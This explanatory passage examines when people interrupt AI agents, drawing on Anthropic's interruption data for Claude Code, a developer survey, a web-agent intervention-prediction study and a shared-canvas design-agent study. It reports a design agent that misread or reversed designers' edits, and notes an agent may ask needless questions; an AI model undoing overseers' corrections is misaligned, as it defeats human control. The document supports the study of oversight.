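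Anthropic had a model sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. The table adds the trigger that each of the common reasons fits best.

| Reason for interrupting | Share | Closest trigger |
|---|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% | Mostly comparative |
| The agent was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% | Malfunction if it was hanging, comparative if it was slow |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% | Neither |
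| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing or deployment | 7% | Usually neither |
| The user changed the requirements | 5% | Neither |

The largest group, at 32%, fits the comparative trigger because the user knew something the agent did not. Some of the corrections in that group would have followed real errors, so part of it belongs under the malfunction trigger. The categories are too broad to separate the two kinds of case.

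About 19% of interruptions fit neither trigger, and the full share could be higher because the listed reasons cover only 68% of interruptions. Someone who changes the requirements wants a different result, but hasn't found a fault and isn't claiming to work better than the agent. Someone who has enough help no longer needs the agent to continue. A developer who insists on deploying the code herself might expect to do it better, or she may just want to be the person who releases it. A rule for overseers should leave people free to interrupt for these reasons, and an organisation that measures needless takeovers shouldn't count these interruptions.

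Agents also stop themselves. In these sessions, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of its stops). This usefully adds to the three methods because the agent asks the user to compare options before it commits to one. Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

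In a survey of developers by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check in when their instructions were ambiguous. Developers who had intervened because an agent misunderstood the task were more likely to want check-ins about ambiguous instructions. An organisation could therefore use its record of past interventions to decide where agents should pause.

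### Predicting interventions on the web

If software could predict when a person would step in, the agent could ask for help at those moments and otherwise leave the person alone. Huq and colleagues tried to predict interventions using their recordings of 20 people completing 400 web tasks with an agent. People intervened to correct errors, to steer the agent towards their preferences and to deal with web pages it couldn't handle. Some never intervened, some stepped in late and finished the task themselves, some alternated with the agent throughout, and some made short early corrections and returned control.

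The best model correctly predicted whether the person would intervene at 85.3% of the steps in a test set, the same accuracy as a program that always predicted no intervention. The published scores imply that the model identified 8 of the 37 steps with an intervention and raised 8 false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines missed interventions and false alarms, was 0.30 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.26 for predicting an intervention at every step.

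There may be a limit to how well any such model can do, because participants often discovered what they wanted only when they saw the agent doing something else. For example, someone who asked it to buy toothpaste might not mention a brand until it picked the wrong one. Until then, a record of the web page wouldn't contain that preference.

Huq and colleagues then gave the agent a version of the model adapted to the user's habits, so that the agent asked for help only when an intervention seemed likely. Sixteen people rated this agent 36.8% higher on average than the original participants had rated the earlier one. The improvement is uncertain because only four people had used both versions and the study did not assign users to versions at random. Higher ratings also don't show that the agent asked at the right times.

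A model trained on past interventions will also prompt people to intervene needlessly, even if it predicts their behavior perfectly, because some of those interventions were needless. Developers who want to support a comparative trigger should train the model on cases where the person's action improved the result, which requires first scoring whether each intervention helped.

### Sharing a workspace and handing back control

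In a shared workspace, the overseer can work at the same time as the agent instead of taking over completely. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied this with professional designers and an agent that built web pages on a shared canvas. Ten designers tried the first version, and 12 others used an improved version over 255 turns.

The 12 designers stopped the agent in 7% of turns, gave it new instructions in 27% and worked alongside it in 34%. One turn could include several of these. Interviews about recordings of the sessions revealed six reasons for stepping in.

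| Reason | Share of turns | Closest trigger |
|---|---|---|
| The quality of the work fell too low | 15.3% | Malfunction or comparative |
| The designer thought of a new task for the agent | 15.3% | Neither |
| The designer wanted to see or use results sooner | 14.5% | Neither |
| The agent chose a valid but unintended interpretation | 10.6% | Comparative |
| The work was ready for fine detail | 9.8% | Comparative |
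| The agent's work gave the designer an idea | 4.3% | Neither |

As with the coding agent, many interventions were unrelated to a fault or to whether the human or the agent would do better. Design may be an extreme case, because people develop their ideas by looking at unfinished work.

The designers' expectations affected how they intervened. They stopped the agent when they thought it couldn't do the task or when they didn't know how to correct it. When showing was easier than explaining, as with the spacing between two elements, they edited the canvas directly. Designers who didn't yet know what the agent could do often just watched, even when they saw a problem. So overseers who are still learning what an agent can do may fail to take over when they should. Son and colleagues combined these patterns into a model of how designers decide, but they fitted it to the same 255 turns and didn't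 test whether it could predict a designer's next action.

Returning control can also cause losses. The first version of the agent couldn't tell the designers' edits from its own, and it sometimes misread or reversed them. Designers who experienced this avoided intervening while it worked. The second version recorded who had changed what and updated its plan to match, and the designers who used it edited alongside it in a third of turns.

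A comparative trigger should therefore account for what is lost when control returns to the agent, as well as when the overseer takes over. An overseer who expects the agent to undo a correction has to either finish the job themselves or leave the mistake alone. Before introducing an agent, an organisation can test for this by having someone make a small correction halfway through a task, let the agent continue, and check at the end whether the correction is still there.
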